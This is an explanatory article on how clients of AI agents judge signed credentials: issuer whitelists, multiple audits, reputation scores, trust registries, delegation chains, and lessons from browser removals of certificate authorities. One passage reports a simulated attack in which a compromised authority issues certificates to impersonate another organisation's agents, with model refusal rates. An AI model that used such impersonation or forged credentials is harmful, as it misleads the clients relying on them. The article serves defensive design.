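# Client-side trust policies for AI agents: issuer whitelists, multiple audits and issuer reputation

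## What a client receives from an unknown AI agent

AI agents are programs, mostly running on a large language model, that carry out tasks by planning steps and calling other software, including other agents. When one company's agent hands work to an outside agent, the outside agent may be incompetent, insecure or an impostor, and its description of itself is weak evidence either way. One remedy is a signed claim, in which a third party examines the agent, then records and digitally signs its findings. The agent can show this claim to whoever asks. A client-side trust policy is the set of rules that the client, the party receiving such claims, uses to decide which ones to rely on.

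The client may be a person, a program or another agent. It can accept claims only from signers on a list it keeps, require several audits to agree, and weigh each signer's past reliability. Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a supplier's contract translated from Japanese. The purchasing agent is the client, and it has found a translation agent that nobody in the company has used before.

### The credential

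The standard vocabulary for signed claims comes from the *VC Data Model* of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards. A credential is a set of claims that an issuer makes about a subject. A holder keeps the credential and presents it to a verifier. Here the translation agent is the subject and usually also the holder. The issuer might be a testing laboratory, and the purchasing agent is the verifier, or client.

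The issuer signs the credential with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, and changing even one character makes the check fail. But an impostor can copy the credential, because it is a file. W3C therefore recommends very short-lived presentations tied to a challenge from the client. Typically, the client sends a fresh random value and the agent signs it with its own private key, which the impostor does not have.

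*AgentDID* (2026), a design for agent identity, includes a sample credential that records an agent's score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use. The score is the average of four part-scores, which range from 0.68 for operating a computer to 0.89 for lateral thinking. The credential also includes a link to the full report and a digital fingerprint of the test data. The design requires issuers to check claims before signing them, and only issuers with suitable qualifications may check claims about legal compliance, such as data protection.

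If the signature on that credential is valid, the client knows that the issuer wrote 0.785, but not whether the agent scored 0.785, whether the issuer ran the test or took the number from the agent's maker, or whether AgentBench is very relevant to translating contracts. W3C states, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." Its standard separates verification, which establishes that a credential is authentic and current, from validation, in which the client applies its own rules to decide whether the claim is good enough for the intended use. The standard specifies verification in detail but leaves validation methods out of scope. Whitelists, audit counts and reputation are all part of validation.

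A credential's dates partly determine whether it is current. The start and end dates are both optional, and a credential with neither counts as valid indefinitely. A client that wants fresh evidence has to set its own age limit.

An issuer can revoke a credential before its end date. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) specifies a W3C method for doing this. The issuer publishes a list of at least 131,072 bits (16 kilobytes before compression), and each credential contains its position in the list. The client downloads the whole list and checks the bit at that position, where 1 means revoked and 0 means not revoked. Because the client downloads the whole list, the request does not reveal to the issuer which agent the client is dealing with. Revocation is permanent, but an issuer can instead suspend a credential, which is reversible.

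With this method, a client may learn of a revocation late, because the row may come with a refresh interval. If the interval is an hour and the client downloads the row at 9:59, a revocation at 10:00 can go unnoticed until 10:59. Revocation also doesn't prove that a claim is false. Longley and colleagues give the example of an issuer that revokes the credential for a university degree because someone compromised the signing mechanism, although the degree itself is still valid.

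### The lookup

The purchasing agent still has to get hold of the credentials. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, proposed a way in July 2025: the NANDA index, a directory of agents designed by a group with members at MIT, Akamai, Cisco and elsewhere. They keep the directory itself very small and put everything that changes often somewhere else. A lookup runs like this:

1. The client submits the agent's name and receives a record called AgentAddr, with a target size of at most 120 bytes. It contains an identifier, addresses for a fuller description, and a limit on how long the client may keep its copy (one hour in the published example).
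2. The client follows an address to the AgentFacts, a signed description of the agent's skills, network endpoints, audits and certificates. The provider can place this file on its own domain or with a third party, and a third-party host keeps the provider from learning who is looking.
3. The client checks the signatures and credentials in the AgentFacts.
4. It picks an endpoint and connects.

The index signs AgentAddr, and credential issuers sign the AgentFacts. The index's signature protects the pointers from tampering but doesn't show whether the agent can translate. Raskar and colleagues make the AgentFacts optional, so a client can skip steps 2 and 3 and go straight from AgentAddr to the endpoint, but it then receives no evidence of the agent's abilities. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a working index with a web page for browsing, a programming interface,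 Google sign-in and ownership controls. An entry in such an index shows that someone with an account created it, not what the agent can do.

Raskar and colleagues print a full sample of AgentFacts for a translation agent, with Salesforce as provider. The skills section describes real-time translation between more than 25 languages, but its list of supported languages has only six, including Japanese. The sample gives a performance score of 4.8 with no stated maximum, availability of 99.93% over 90 days, and a last audit on 1 April 2025 by "Capabilities Auditor v2.1". A certificate with the level "verified" runs from 15 March 2025 to 15 March 2026. The audit is dated seventeen days after the certificate was issued, so the certificate cannot be based on that audit.

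This example only illustrates a format, so it would be unfair to judge it as a real agent's credentials. Still, a signature over the whole file would pass the check despite the mismatch over languages. The sample certificate is also valid for one year, although the text proposes credentials that last under five minutes so that a withdrawn claim expires quickly. A client that never checks a revocation list could therefore rely on a withdrawn claim for up to a year with the sample certificate, compared with five minutes at most under the proposal.

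### How agent cards have changed

Raskar and colleagues compare AgentFacts with the agent card of A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for passing tasks between agents that Google launched in April 2025. The card is a file on the agent's own web server that lists the agent's name, skills and endpoints. They describe the card's attributes as self-declared and protected by an ordinary encrypted web connection and an optional access token. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes the card in much the same way, but the two papers share five authors, so it adds little independent support. An encrypted connection shows that the server controls its domain name, but provides no evidence about the code or behaviour of the agent behind that name.

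That contrast is now partly out of date. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that cards gained a signature field in version 0.3 in July 2025, the same month as the NANDA proposal, and that version 1.0 specified how to create and check signatures. Version 1.0 was released in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol. Signing is still optional under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which recommends but does not require that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Both signing and verifying are also opt-in in AG2, a framework for building agents, according to its *Card Signing* documentation.

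People disagree about whether a signed card verifies identity. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes it as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare says signing protects a card's integrity but leaves identity unsolved, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, also credit A2A's signatures only with integrity.

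The checking procedure in the specification supports the narrower view. A client may fetch the public key from an address that the signature itself supplies, so someone who invents a card can also create a key, publish it at their own address, and pass the check. To learn who signed, the client has to tie the key to a provider it knows, either by already holding the key or by checking whose domain serves it. The troubleshooting section of *A2A Quickstart*, the guide to the open-source signing tool JACS, explains that a card can come back as valid but not allowed because the signature is correct but the client's policy rejects the signer.

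With the right key, a client can verify who wrote a signed card, but the card is still the provider's own description of its product. AgentFacts still differs in that it can hold claims by outside issuers, although in the published sample the provider itself issues the certificate.

### Three policies in one sentence

Raskar and colleagues leave it to clients to judge issuers, and describe how to do so in a single sentence. Clients may accept credentials only from whitelisted authorities, require a threshold such as "at least two independent audits", and check an issuer's reputation through embedded Trust Reputation Scores. For high-risk agents, such as those in finance or healthcare, they say clients should draw on several sources. The paper is a design proposal and reports no trial of these policies.

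The policies give the purchasing agent very little help with the sample record. A whitelist helps only if someone in the company has already decided whether to include Salesforce, and for which claims. A two-audit rule rejects the unknown agent because the record names only one auditor. A reputation rule cannot be applied because the record has no Trust Reputation Score. The 4.8 in the record rates the unknown agent's performance, not the reliability of whoever vouches for it.

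The paper by Raskar and colleagues requires AgentFacts to come from an authority "authorized under the NANDA trust framework" or under a federated authority for a given field, but it gives no criteria for authorisation. Authorities may also sign for one another across "trust zones", and the paper does not specify whether a client that whitelists one of them also accepts the others. It lists the governance of credentials among its open questions, including how to allow automated updates without "trust inflation".

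The design does not define independence either. It allows chains in which organisation A certifies a capability and organisation B endorses it. If B signed after reading A's report, without running its own test, a client that counts signatures would count two audits when only one test was done.

Raskar and colleagues leave the computation of the score to future work, and their remarks about it are hard to reconcile. They call the score "embedded", which suggests that the record already contains a number, yet they advise clients to recompute it at every new session, which would require a formula and data. They also mention a trust score based on monitoring behaviour, which sounds like a measure of the agent rather than the issuer.

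### Four ways a false claim gets accepted

The purchasing agent can go wrong in four ways when it accepts a claim such as "this agent translates Japanese contracts accurately and keeps them confidential". Each policy helps prevent only some of these errors.

| How the false claim gets in | Signature check | Whitelist | Several audits | Issuer reputation | Expiry and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
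| Forged or stolen signature | Stops forgery, not theft | Can supply the genuine key | Thief needs more keys | No help | Limits the damage from theft |
| Issuer with no authority over the claim | No help | Main defence | No help | Little help | No help |
| Issuer deceived or corrupt | No help | Some help | Main defence | Main defence | Only after discovery |
| Claim true once but not now | No help | No help | Only with an age limit | Little help | Main defence |

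**Forged or stolen signature.** A forger without the issuer's private key cannot produce a signature that passes, provided the client checks it against the right public key. A whitelist that stores each issuer's public key with its name prevents a forger from passing off another key as the issuer's. A thief who has the private key is harder to stop, because the client cannot tell the thief's signatures from the issuer's own, and they carry the issuer's whitelisted name and reputation. Requiring two audits from different issuers at least forces the thief to steal a second key. Otherwise, the client depends on the issuer to notice the theft and revoke the key, and on its own software to check for revocation. The A2A specification forbids verification with expired or revoked keys.

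An unknown AI agent may present a claim signed by an issuer that isn't qualified to make it. For example, a translators' association may be able to judge an agent's Japanese but know nothing about data security. If it signs a claim that the agent keeps contracts confidential, that claim is worth little, even if the signature is genuine and the signer is honest. W3C describes verifiers as trusting "certain issuers for certain claims", so a whitelist guards against this problem only if it specifies which claims each issuer may make. Additional signatures from equally unqualified issuers do not help, and a good reputation earned on language tests does not carry over to data security.

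**Issuer deceived or corrupt.** In this case, a genuine issuer signs a false claim about the agent. The provider may have shown the issuer a better version of the agent than the one it sells, or paid for a favorable verdict. A whitelist helps to the extent that the client chose careful issuers, but it accepts every mistake a listed issuer makes. A second audit can catch what the first auditor missed, if the same trick does not fool both. Reputation works more slowly, since an issuer's record worsens only after somebody finds its errors.

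A claim about an agent can be true when it is issued and false later. For example, a laboratory may test an agent honestly in March, and in April the provider may change the underlying model or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the agent's behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between agents and people, because an agent's configuration can change between enrolment and action, and even an unchanged agent can respond differently to the same input. So a credential for what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*". An old credential can satisfy a whitelist, an audit count and a reputation threshold at once. Short expiry dates limit how old the evidence can get. Revocation is quicker where it works, but the issuer has to hear about the change, and the provider, who is best placed to report it, stands to lose the credential.

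## Choosing which issuers to accept

The whitelist, the client's list of accepted issuers, matters a great deal because a design for agent credentials may assume that issuers do their job correctly. *AgentDID*, for example, makes this assumption. Its security definition covers an attacker who controls any number of agents and the network between them, but it does not cover false claims from a careless issuer.

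The simplest whitelist contains only issuers' names. The client then accepts any claim a listed issuer signs, about any agent, until the issuer is removed from the list. A better entry has four fields: the issuer's identity, the claims it may vouch for, the agents it may vouch for, and the dates between which it may do so.

### Writing an entry

A whitelist entry should identify the issuer by its public key or by an identifier that leads to the key, because anyone can write the name "Salesforce" in a file. The identifier did:web:salesforce.com points software to a key on Salesforce's own domain. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which each organisation publishes its keys at a fixed web address with a start and end date for each. The dates overlap so that the organisation can replace a key without interruption. A client can instead store the key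 itself. This protects the client if someone takes over the issuer's domain and publishes a different key, but when the issuer changes keys, the entry stops working until someone updates it.

Claim types work well as a hierarchy. Rodriguez writes an agent's capabilities as paths, and a grant covers its own path and everything below it. A grant for workflow/approval covers workflow/approval/invoice, but not the broader workflow, workflow/review or workflow/approvals. Software that checks only whether a path starts with the same letters would wrongly accept workflow/approvals. The purchasing agent's company could define translation/legal/japanese in the same way, so that a credential for translating hotel reviews does not count.

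A whitelist entry can limit agents by web domain. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a standard for groups of organisations that rely on one another's services, specifies a notation for this. The pattern .example.com covers host.example.com and my.host.example.com but not example.com itself, and an exclusion always overrides a permission. A domain doesn't distinguish between versions of an agent, though. *Verifiable Credentials*, documentation from AGNTCY, a project that builds infrastructure for agents, describes separate "badges" for different versions and patched releases of the same agent. A client that wants to accept only the tested version has to check the version as well as the agent.

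The signing date in a credential is whatever the signer wrote, so a thief with an old key can backdate a new credential to a time when the client still accepted that key. The client should therefore require both the signing date and today's date to fall within the dates on the issuer's whitelist entry. An end date also makes the company review the entry, even if nothing has prompted it to remove the issuer.

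Here is a whitelist that the purchasing agent might use on 1 December 2026. Apart from Salesforce, the issuers are invented.

| Issuer | Claims it may vouch for | Agents it may vouch for | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce (did:web:salesforce.com) | Which company runs the agent | Those under .salesforce.com | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Translators' association (stored key) | Accuracy between Japanese and English | Any | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027 |
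| Security laboratory (stored key) | Confidentiality of customers' documents | Any | 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| The company's own test team (stored key) | Accuracy and confidentiality | Versions in the team's test log | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |

The client accepts a credential only if a single entry in the list matches its key, claim, agent and dates. This list allows five combinations of issuer and claim. If it gave only the four issuers' names, the client would accept all 12 combinations, because there are three types of claim (operator, accuracy and confidentiality).

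Suppose a small firm in Osaka offers a translation agent with a credential for the accuracy of its Japanese, signed by the translators' association on 12 October 2026. The purchasing agent accepts the credential because the signing key matches the one it has stored for the association, its policy allows the association to certify accuracy and to vouch for any agent, and both dates are in range.

The firm also presents a credential in which the association vouches for the agent's confidentiality. No entry matches it, because the association's entry doesn't include confidentiality and the laboratory's entry, which does, has a different key. A program that checked separately whether the key and the claim type appeared anywhere on the list would accept this credential by mistake. The purchasing agent now has acceptable evidence that the Osaka agent translates well, but none that it keeps information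 confidential. The purchasing agent should hold back the contract until the laboratory or the test team has examined the Osaka agent.

### When the provider certifies itself

In the sample record by Raskar and colleagues, Salesforce certifies its own translation agent. The sample certificate expired on 15 March 2026. If Salesforce renewed and properly signed it, a client whose whitelist includes Salesforce would accept it, but a certificate that a company issues for its own agent is little better than the agent's description of itself.

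The purchasing agent's list rejects the certificate, though partly by luck. The certificate gives the level "verified" without specifying what was verified, so it matches no claim type. If Salesforce also ran a respected security-testing service, the purchasing company might add confidentiality to Salesforce's entry. A clearer certificate from Salesforce on the confidentiality of its own agent would then match every field. To reject that certificate, the client needs a separate rule: for claims about quality or safety, the issuer must not be the agent's provider or belong to the same group of companies.

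This rule is hard to apply to the sample because the record identifies the provider as did:web:salesforce.com but the issuer only as "Salesforce". A simple string comparison would treat them as different parties and let the certificate through. The client should reject any credential whose issuer has no proper identifier. Even with proper identifiers, a subsidiary with its own domain would appear unrelated to its parent, so somebody has to keep a record of which issuers belong to which companies.

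The record identifies the auditor only by name, "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", and the version number suggests a program, not a firm. It gives no key, domain or identifier for the auditor, so no whitelist entry can match it. The record also gives an address for the audit evidence on IPFS, a file-sharing network. IPFS derives a file's address from its contents, so the client can detect any change to the file, but can't tell from the address who wrote it.

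Unlike claims about quality, claims about an agent's identity should come from the organisation that runs it. Salesforce knows which agents are its own, so a client should not rely on anyone else to identify them. In Rodriguez's scheme, an agent's name begins with its organisation's domain, and the client rejects any attestation from a different issuer. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) imposes the same condition on certificates. An attestation in Rodriguez's scheme also lists the agent's capabilities, but these are always the organisation's claims about its own agent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that they do not prove competence. A client therefore needs separate rules for identity and quality, because the identity rule would let organisations certify the quality of their own agents, and the quality rule would reject Salesforce's attestations of which agents it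 runs.

### Where lists come from

The purchasing agent's company wrote its own list, so it fully controls each issuer's scope. But somebody has to examine every issuer, and a company that deals with agents from many trades and countries may not know who is competent to judge those agents. Such a company may want to use a list written by someone else.

An industry body could publish an issuer whitelist. *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026), a W3C community group report, proposes a format in which the list is itself a signed credential. In one example, an education commission recognises a university as an issuer of bachelor's degrees and a community college as an issuer of associate degrees, and each permission links to a template for the credential. A simpler example lists the two institutions without permissions, so permissions are optional.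 The format has no dedicated field for limiting which people or agents an issuer may vouch for, so a client that imports such a list has to add that limit itself.

Anyone may publish a list in this format, and an agent may give the client a list along with its credentials. The client then doesn't have to request the list from the publisher, so the publisher doesn't learn which agent the client is dealing with. But a dishonest agent could supply a list written by its accomplices. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that one bad list can spread quickly from party to party, and they expect clients to vet the publisher independently.

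A mismatch between issuer and key is easy to miss, and one appears in Jeyakumar and colleagues' own examples. Both college lists name the education commission as issuer but point to an accreditor's key. A client should refuse the lists unless the commission has authorised that key. Jeyakumar and colleagues call the format experimental and unfit for production use.

States also keep lists. EU trusted lists are XML files that follow the ETSI TS 119 612 standard and contain the providers' certificates, according to FBK's slides *Trust Frameworks in Digital Identity*. According to *The Infrastructure of Trust*, part of Italy's documentation for digital wallets, a credential issuer joins the federation by proving its eligibility to a registrar and then obtaining authorisation from the federation's authorities. Few clients could do that much vetting themselves, but the state does it for its own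 purposes. EU trusted lists cover services such as electronic signatures, and a reliable provider of those may know nothing about testing translation agents.

A platform that hosts agents can also decide who certifies them. Raskar and colleagues allow for agent stores run by companies such as Salesforce, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They place the credential authorities for enterprise-controlled registries within the enterprise's own compliance and audit teams. This makes sense for agents that work inside the company, but an outside client is again relying on self-certification, now for every agent in the store.

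A client can still use borrowed lists if it treats the issuers on them as candidates. For instance, it might accept any issuer on a translation council's list, but only for claims about accuracy, and only for agents whose providers have no tie to the issuer. The client then has to judge one council instead of fifty associations.

### Asking whether an issuer is authorised

A borrowed list can be long and change often, so it may be easier for software to look up one issuer at a time. *ToIP Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0* (O'Donnell, Kesselman and Reed, 2026) standardises these lookups for trust registries, which are services that store authorities' statements about whom they have authorised. A query must name an authority, an issuer, an action and a resource. The purchasing agent could ask whether the translation council (authority) has authorised the translators' association (issuer)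 to issue (action) accuracy credentials (resource). The reply repeats these parts and adds a true-or-false answer and the time of the evaluation.

The query can also include a date, and the registry then answers as of that date. For the double date check described above, the client sends one query for the day the association signed the credential and one for today.

The query has no standard place for the agent that the credential describes. A client can put extra conditions in an optional "context" object, but a registry must ignore any condition it doesn't recognise and answer the rest of the query. The purchasing agent might ask whether the association may vouch for agents made in Osaka and get "true" from a registry that ignored the Osaka condition. It is safer for the client to check the agent directly.

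A "true" answer is also only as reliable as the authority behind it. O'Donnell and colleagues give nation states, universities, churches and online communities as examples of possible authorities, and an authority need not be a legal entity. So the client still needs a whitelist of authorities, though it should be shorter than a whitelist of issuers. Two authorities may also use the same resource name for different things. "Translation-accuracy" could mean a supervised exam under one and a questionnaire under another. The protocol requires each authority to make its rules discoverable, but somebody at the company has to read them. No formal test suite exists yet for checking that a registry follows the protocol. Each query also reveals to the registry's operator which issuer the client is checking.

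A client can instead put its whitelist into its request to the agent. *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0* (Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025), which became final in July 2025, defines a protocol for requesting and presenting credentials. Its query language has a field called trusted_authorities, which lets a client ask only for credentials from issuers it would accept. The working group added this field to the draft in April 2025, as Heenan announced in *OID4VP draft 25 published* (2025).

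*DCQL (Digital Credential Query Language)*, documentation from the software company iGrant.io, describes two ways to fill in the field. The client can name a trusted list in the EU format or give the identifier of a certificate authority's key. The documentation calls the key identifier "only a filter, not a proof of trust". Anyone who makes a certificate can copy another authority's identifier into it, so the client has to check the signatures when the credential arrives.

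A verifier that relies on a list of trusted issuers also needs to check that the list is authentic. In *dcql basic credential query with trusted authority*, a worked example from iGrant.io, a verifier accepts a university degree only if the issuer is on a stored list. The example doesn't supply the certificates needed to check the list's signature, so the software marks the signature as unverified. If someone had added their own issuer to the list before it was stored, the verifier would accept that issuer's degrees.

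OpenID Federation uses trust marks for a similar purpose. A trust mark is a signed statement that a federation member meets a defined set of requirements. The federation's top authority, called the trust anchor, can publish a table of who may issue each type of mark, which amounts to a whitelist organised by claim. An empty list of issuers means that anybody may issue the mark, but a programmer could easily take it to mean nobody. The specification's example table has one type of mark with an empty list and another with a single permitted issuer.

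A federation may let members sign their own trust marks, so a client that counts every valid mark as an outside opinion can end up accepting self-certification. Hedberg and colleagues recommend that issuers of marks with no expiration date offer a way to check whether a mark is still valid. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Federation for Wallet Architectures* (2026) applies the same federation standard to digital wallets and the issuers that supply them with credentials.

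### Issuers that admit other issuers

The body that sets the requirements for a trust mark can let other bodies issue it. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspection, where a government sets the rules and commercial garages inspect the cars. The owner of the mark signs a delegation for each issuer, and the client checks both the delegation and the mark. The client therefore relies on the owner's choice of issuers instead of choosing each one itself.

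Longer chains work the same way, with each authority vouching for the one below. In cross-signing, authorities of equal standing vouch for each other, as the "trust zones" of Raskar and colleagues may do. A client that follows such links without limit can quickly lose track of which issuers it accepts. If every authority admits five others and the client follows links to depth *d*, one whitelist entry lets in up to 1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5^*d* issuers, which is 6 at depth one, 31 at depth two and 156 at depth three. A client that had chosen two outside testers, the translators' association and the security laboratory, could then be accepting 312 issuers at depth three.

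Hedberg and colleagues define a maximum path length, which limits the number of intermediate bodies between the authority that sets it and the issuer at the end of the chain. Suppose an international council vouches for a national body, the national body for a regional one, and the regional one for a laboratory. This chain has two intermediates, so it passes if the council's limit is 2 and fails if it is 1. With a limit of 0, the council can admit only issuers it vouches for directly. Any authority along the chain may set its own limit, and exceeding any of these limits invalidates the chain.

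But these limits are optional, and the authorities set them, not the client. A client that relies on the council to set a limit has no protection if the council sets none, so the client should set its own. Zero links is a sensible default for the purchasing agent, and its company might allow one link for an authority whose admission procedure someone has read.

Limiting a chain's depth restricts the number of issuers but not what they may vouch for. Rodriguez's version of cross-signing addresses this by having the client trust the newcomer only "for specific scopes". The safest reading is that an admitted issuer may vouch for a claim only if the client's entry and every link in between allow it. Suppose the translators' association cross-signs a partner in Seoul for both accuracy and confidentiality. The purchasing agent accepts the association only for accuracy between Japanese and English,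 so it should accept the partner for that at most. Hedberg and colleagues apply the same principle to technical settings. When two authorities in a chain each publish a list of permitted values, the client keeps only the values on both lists.

Under the standard, a client must ignore any additional type of constraint that it doesn't understand. If a federation invented a constraint such as "may vouch only for translation agents", older software would skip it and accept the issuer for everything. An authority can mark policy operators as critical, so that software that doesn't understand them rejects the chain, but the section on constraints has no equivalent safeguard.

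O'Donnell and colleagues describe recognition in TRQP as a referral between peers, and give the example of France recognising Germany's authority to issue passports. If Germany in turn recognises a third country, it doesn't follow that France does. A client that relies on France should ask France about the third country rather than infer the answer from the two referrals.

### How much scope limits help

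Web browsers generally don't limit authorities to tight scopes. They accept a certificate for any site from any authority on their list, so the weakest authority can endanger every site. Hedberg and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on web certificates for signing keys, noting that systems differ in which authorities they trust and that supposedly trustworthy certificates have been compromised in notable cases.

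To test a scope limit for agents, Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority, and required each authority to vouch only for its own organisation. In one attack, an authority in the federation issued a certificate for another organisation, as a compromised authority might. They ran the attack on five language models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. With no defences, 75% of the attempts failed. With the certificate checks on, all of them failed.

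The rise from 75% to 100% understates the value of the limit. Nothing checked certificates in the undefended runs, so the 75% reflects how often the models happened to refuse the request. A different model or a more innocent-looking request could have produced a much lower figure. A fixed rule in code that compares two names should reach 100%, so that result mainly confirms that the code works. All the organisations ran in a single process on one system, and the attack runs used only two of the eight.

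The limit reduces the number of possible pairings of authority and organisation from 64 to eight, because each of the eight authorities can vouch only for its own organisation instead of for all eight. To impersonate an organisation, an attacker must now compromise that organisation's own authority, whereas before, compromising any of the eight would have been enough.

Accepting only one issuer per organisation is the right protection for identity, but it can't work for audits, because an auditor is useful for vouching for other organisations' agents. The security laboratory on the purchasing agent's list may vouch only for confidentiality and only until 28 February 2027, and it may not admit anyone else. Within those limits, it can still be wrong about any agent on the market.

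## Removing failed issuers and admitting new ones

When a listed issuer fails, the client has to decide what to do about everything that issuer has signed. Web browsers have been making this decision the longest. Their issuers are certificate authorities, which sign certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. Each browser relies on a whitelist of authorities, called a root store. If a listed authority signs a false certificate for google.com, whoever holds the matching private key can pose as Google to that browser's users.

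### Three removals

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, lost control of its signing servers in the summer of 2011. The security company Fox-IT reconstructed the attack in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the breach. On 28 August someone publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

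Once the certificate was public, removal was quick. Microsoft removed DigiNotar from recent versions of Windows on 29 August, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, acted the same week after Google warned it (Mozilla, 2011). But by 29 August, 41 days had passed since DigiNotar found the intruder. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists three reasons for complete removal, which were DigiNotar's silence, the unknown extent of the breach and the fact that real attacks had occurred. Mozilla then knew of more than 200 false certificates. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 and called its list incomplete.

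The removal affected Dutch government websites, which used DigiNotar certificates. Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates at its request, but ended the exemption days later, after the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance that the certificates were safe. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight signing servers, including one that issued government certificates. Microsoft delayed its full block in the Netherlands by a week to give the government time to replace certificates, according to *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011).

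Symantec took far longer to remove. It was the largest authority by number of certificates issued, according to *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021), a study of root stores. On 19 January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to Symantec certificates that broke industry rules (3DTested, *Google Details Plan To Distrust Symantec Certificates*). CircleID (2017) reported that in March Google put the number of improperly issued certificates at 30,000 or more and announced a gradual removal, and that Symantec strongly objected. According to CIO Dive, Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without enough oversight.

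*Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) describes how Google removed Symantec in stages. Chrome 65 blocked certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due around 17 April 2018, blocked those issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70, due around 16 October 2018, blocked the rest. The last stage came almost 21 months after the forum post. Any website that had not replaced its certificate by the deadline stopped working in Chrome, although companies could switch the block off until January 2019.

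On 27 June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that it would drop Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises rather than a break-in. A Google engineer had reported more than 20,000 Entrust certificates that lacked a required field, according to Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome's Root Store*. Entrust considered the fault harmless and had no plan to stop issuing such certificates or revoke the existing ones. Mozilla followed Google on 31 July. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments closely resembled those it had made in 2020 and then broken.

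Chrome refused Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox refused those issued after 30 November. Earlier certificates stayed valid until they expired, so websites had time to change issuer. This approach worked well in browsers but caused trouble in software that copied Mozilla's list.

Google has since used the same method on smaller authorities. On 30 May 2025 it announced that Chrome would refuse certificates issued by Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after 31 July, because of what *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) calls "patterns of concerning behavior". Removals can also be routine. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* gives 1 July 2026 as the date for Chrome to drop three DigiCert roots (the top-level certificates stored in a whitelist), because Google now requires separate roots for website certificates. Certificates issued under them before that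 date remain valid until they expire.

### Remove, cut off or narrow

Immediate removal is appropriate when the extent of a breach is unknown. At DigiNotar, the intruder had tampered with the logs. The signing software could also produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so no rule based on those details could have told the two apart.

Deleting an issuer from the list may not be enough, because another listed issuer can vouch for it. Mozilla found that DigiNotar certificates could still pass if another authority had cross-signed them, so it marked DigiNotar as explicitly distrusted (*Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates*, 2011). The French authority Certinomis later cross-signed StartCom, an authority browsers had already rejected, and disclosed this 111 days late. A client therefore needs a separate block list that overrides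 its whitelist.

A cut-off date suits an issuer whose older work is probably sound. Suppose the purchasing agent's company learns on 1 March 2027 that the translators' association stopped testing on 1 January but kept signing accuracy credentials. The company has approved 30 translation agents based on the association's credentials, 24 of which date from 2026. Deleting the association would disqualify all 30 agents, while a cut-off of 31 December 2026 would disqualify only the six with later credentials.

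This cut-off requires a whitelist entry with separate end dates for signing and acceptance. The company can then move the end date for signing back to 31 December and leave the end date for acceptance at 30 June 2027. With a single end date for both, the cut-off would disqualify all 30 agents.

Narrower measures are also possible. When the authority Comodo issued bad certificates in 2011, it contained the problem and reported it immediately, and Mozilla blocked only those certificates. After a 2015 forgery case involving the Chinese authority CNNIC, Apple removed CNNIC but still accepted 1,429 individually listed certificates. Entrust kept a reduced role after 2024. It vets applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which remains responsible for checking domains and for issuing and revoking certificates.

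Removing an issuer may hurt honest providers of AI agents more than removing a certificate authority hurts honest website owners. A website can often get a new certificate in minutes by proving again that it controls its domain, whereas an agent whose auditor has failed needs a new audit. Clients may suffer less than web users, because a purchasing agent can hire another translator, while someone who wants to reach her bank's website can't use a different bank's. Immediate removal is therefore practical for a client with several suppliers, even when it is unfair to some of them.

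### A date the issuer cannot write

A cut-off date fails if the issuer can backdate its credentials. The Chinese authority WoSign did this to get around a ban, effective 1 January 2016, on certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated cryptographic method. WoSign first denied the backdating, then admitted to 64 such certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). It had also secretly bought StartCom. A public log helped expose the scheme. The Register (2016) reported that a StartCom certificate Mozilla believed was backdated had entered the log only in June 2016.

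After catching WoSign and StartCom backdating certificates, Mozilla refused their certificates dated after 21 October 2016 (*Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016). This cutoff still relied on dates written by the two companies. Mozilla threatened immediate removal if it found more backdating, and it removed both companies completely in 2017. *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) calls this kind of threat "pretty meaningless". Firefox did not yet require authorities to log their certificates, so an authority could keep a backdated certificate out of the logs.

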